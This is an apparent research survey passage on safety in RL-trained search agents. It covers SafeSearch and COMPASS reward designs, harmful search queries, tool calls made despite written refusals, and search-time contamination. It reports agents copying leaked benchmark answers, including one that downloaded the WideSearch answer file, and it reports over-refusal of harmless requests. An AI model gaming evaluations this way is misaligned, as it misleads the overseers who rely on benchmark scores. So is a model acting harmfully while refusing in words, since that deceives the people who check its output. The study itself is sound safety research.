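Search training left the instruct models' refusals almost intact. Both agents usually opened with a refusal, and Qwen often followed it with a harmless search. For example, when asked how to launder money, it looked up the legal consequences. The base models scored far lower after the same training, so the refusals evidently came from the earlier instruction training.

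The agents' search queries were less safe than their answers. The judge rated 18.7% of Qwen's queries as harmful, typically a first query that restated the request. For Llama the share was 52.1%, but Llama sent only 23 queries across all 299 requests, so only about a dozen were harmful. In adversarial tests, the trained agents sent far more harmful queries than the original instruct models. The paper's later version, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, reports that this weakness appeared after as few as 50 training steps.

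*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan et al., 2025) found a larger effect on ordinary use. It used 1,732 harmful requests from three sets, one of them made up of adversarially worded prompts. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with its own training runs and a different judge. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over the three sets.

| Study and model | No search engine | Search engine, before RL | After answer-only RL |
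|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, Qwen 3B, PPO | 49.4 | 60.0 | 67.8 |
| Zhan and colleagues, Qwen 7B, PPO | 37.4 | 46.8 | 52.0 |
| Zhan and colleagues, Qwen 7B, GRPO | 37.4 | 46.8 | 40.6 |
| Shen and colleagues, Qwen 7B | 45.9 | 52.1 | 57.8 |
| Shen and colleagues, Llama 8B | 19.1 | 27.3 | 43.9 |

Access to a search engine raised the harmful share by 6 to 11 points before any training. *Information Retrieval Induced Safety Degradation in AI Agents* similarly reports that safeguards weakened as models moved from no retrieval to Wikipedia and then to the open web. Answer-only RL added another 5 to 17 points in four of the five comparisons.

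With GRPO, however, the harmful share fell by 6 points. That run used a stronger KL penalty and the stabilising term from Deng and colleagues. Both could keep the agent close to its starting point, but neither obviously explains why the agent improved. So an answer-only reward doesn't always weaken refusals, and the outcome seems to depend on training details that nobody chose with safety in mind.

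The prompts may explain part of the disagreement with Yang and colleagues. Zhan and colleagues told their agent to support "ANY user instruction", while Yang and colleagues told theirs to answer the given question. Zhan and colleagues also tested 300 harmless requests that only sound dangerous. The untrained 7B agent refused 5.4% of them and the PPO agent trained on answers refused 1.0%, so the training did make this agent less likely to refuse.

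Some evidence suggests that safety training can survive later training for other goals. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents for safety and then for helpfulness, and 84% of the safety gains remained. Both stages used DPO, though, so this is only indirect evidence about search RL.

### Scoring the answer and each query

SafeSearch mixes 12,204 harmful requests into the training data, alongside 79,168 ordinary questions. Ordinary questions still earn exact match, minus 0.1 for broken format. For a well-formatted response to a harmful request, the reward is

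reward = 0.5 × (F + 0.01 × sum of 0.9^(t − 1) × v_t)

A judge model supplies both parts of the reward. *F* is −1.5 if the final answer is harmful, and otherwise a helpfulness score from 1 (a bare refusal) to 4 (a full and safe answer). The value *v_t* is +1 if query *t* is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe. The software attaches each query's score to the token that closes the query, rather than to the end of the attempt.

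One of the paper's examples is a user who asks how to track someone's location without consent. The agent might explain the law and suggest legal alternatives, which could earn a helpfulness score of 3. Four possible attempts would then earn:

| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| One safe query, safe answer with helpfulness 3 | 1.505 |
| One unsafe query, the same answer | 1.483 |
| Bare refusal without searching | 0.5 |
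| One unsafe query, harmful answer | −0.768 |

The reward strongly favours a useful safe answer over a bare refusal. The query term, by contrast, makes a difference of only about 0.02.

Zhan and colleagues removed parts of this reward to see what each contributed. The table covers the 7B agent trained with PPO. Harm, helpfulness and search rate are averages over the three sets of harmful requests, and helpfulness counts only safe answers. Accuracy is exact match averaged over TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Bamboogle.

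| Training reward | Harmful (%) | Helpfulness (1–4) | Searched (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 52.0 | 2.56 | 68.0 | 44.0 |
| Full SafeSearch | 1.4 | 2.50 | 11.7 | 45.2 |
| No query term | 6.1 | 2.34 | 33.8 | 43.2 |
| No helpfulness term | 2.0 | 1.65 | 21.4 | 43.5 |
| Neither term | 1.2 | 1.61 | 6.2 | 41.3 |

Harmful responses almost disappeared, and the agent answered ordinary questions as well as before, probably because those questions kept their own reward and the agent only had to learn to treat harmful requests differently. The method worked less well at 3B, where 26.1% of responses were still harmful.

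An agent rewarded only for safe final answers was as safe as one trained with the query term, but it mostly refused. Rewarding helpfulness as well gave the agent a reason to look for useful detail, and it searched more and did more harm. Adding the query term then reduced harm from 6.1% to 1.4%. Zhan and colleagues found that every positive weight they tried did better than a weight of zero, which makes it less likely that the result came from one lucky run, although all those runs were compared with the same baseline.

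The 1.4% figure is probably too low. GPT-OSS-20B both supplied the training reward and graded the test, so the agent could have learned to score well with that particular judge. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, which matched human labels more often, SafeSearch's harmful share was 9.6%, compared with 55.5% for answer-only training. SafeSearch's safe answers were also no more helpful than the untrained agent's.

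Shen and colleagues retrained SafeSearch and got 20.0% with Qwen 7B and 24.8% with Llama 8B, so the Llama agent was still more harmful than Llama without a search engine. With Qwen, their version was nearly as accurate as answer-only training (33.1% against 34.1%). They were testing a rival method and may have tuned SafeSearch less carefully than its inventors did, but they found an effect in the same direction.

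SafeSearch also refused 12.1% of the 300 harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, compared with 1.0% for answer-only training. Without the helpfulness term, it refused 27.3%. Some of these refusals were reasonable answers to ambiguous requests. In one, the agent declined to help imitate a dangerous chemical reaction for a video but offered to suggest safer visual effects.

### A harmless answer can follow a harmful query

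An agent may search for ways to stalk someone, read the results and then decline to help. A reward based only on the final answer scores this the same as an immediate refusal, so it reinforces the query along with the refusal. The next time, the agent may use what it finds. The query also reaches an outside service before anyone can check the answer. If the agent has tools that send messages or make payments, the call itself can cause harm.

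Refusing in words and refusing to act are partly separate behaviours. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave seven open models a tool for opening a web page and 296 harmful requests that each named a page. None of the models had been trained with search RL. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also refused in writing in the same turn. Someone who read only the text would have counted these as refusals.

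Mistral-7B, by contrast, rarely opened the page, but when it left the page unopened, it wrote a harmful answer from memory 64.5% of the time. A designer therefore needs to score both the tool call and the answer.

Training on written refusals sometimes carries over to tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained seven models this way, once each. In three of them, the training cut harmful calls by 20 to 62 percentage points and left harmless calls almost unchanged. In the other four, it also disrupted harmless tool use.

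Filtering is a simpler remedy, but it reduced harm only slightly. When Zhan and colleagues blocked unsafe queries from their 7B agent trained with an answer-only reward, the harm rate fell from 52.0% to 48.8%. Removing unsafe documents instead brought it to 50.9%. A filter keeps some dangerous text away from the agent but doesn't make the agent less likely to answer from memory or from innocent-looking pages.

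Scoring queries one at a time leaves a similar gap, because an agent can split a harmful task into queries that each look harmless. Shen and colleagues found harmful answers even in attempts where a judge had rated every query safe. Their method, COMPASS, explores many attempts at a harmful request and, in those that end badly, finds the earliest risky step, which can be reasoning, a query or an answer. The model then writes a safer version of that step, and DPO trains it to prefer the safer version. Later risky steps provide further training pairs. COMPASS lowered harm to 18.0% with Qwen and 14.6% with Llama, using about 10,000 training examples compared with SafeSearch's 91,000. It beat the retrained SafeSearch by a small margin with Qwen and a clear margin with Llama.

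### When the web contains the answer key

An answer reward also doesn't depend on where a correct answer came from. On the live web, the agent can find a page that gives the test question with its answer, as with the leaked BrowseComp answers. Han, Mankikar and colleagues named this problem search-time contamination (*Search-Time Data Contamination*, 2025). NIST, the US standards agency, points out that it can affect even a benchmark published after the model's release, whose questions the model can't have seen in training.

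In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. They report that for about 3% of questions, the agents found datasets with the correct answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Accuracy on those questions fell when the team blocked the site. Even 3% can matter, because several of the leading BrowseComp scores are less than a point apart.

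Keenable, a company that sells web search for agents, published a record of an agent that downloaded the answer file for the WideSearch benchmark instead of searching.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates three levels of leakage. An agent may see search results whose URLs reveal the benchmark, find the source used to write the question, or find the answer itself. PulseAugur's *Research paper warns of 'Search-Time Contamination' inflating AI agent benchmarks* reports that this leakage inflates results by up to 4%. Whether the second level counts as leakage is debatable, because for many questions a good researcher should find the original article.

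These figures come from evaluation, and it is unknown how often leaked answers affect training, but the incentive to copy them could be strong. If one of eight attempts at a hard question copies a leaked answer and the other seven fail without copying, GRPO gives the copied one an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight with all-or-nothing rewards. Training would then reinforce copying most strongly on the hardest questions. DeepResearcher's filter removes questions the model can answer from memory, so it would not catch questions whose answers are leaked on the web.

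Blocking known pages removes the copies that are easiest to find, but other sites can host the same questions, and someone has to keep the list current. Checking sources also helps, because a leaked answer rarely names the people and places that link it to the question, so a copied answer would earn little credit for evidence under CaRR's rubric. But the answer would still earn most of CaRR's reward, so an agent would gain from copying whenever honest research was likely to fail. To remove that incentive, a judge would have to recognise the leaked page and cancel the whole reward.

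A fixed collection of pages gives designers more control than the live web, because they can search it for test questions before training starts. But it has less variety, and they still have to look for reworded copies of the questions.
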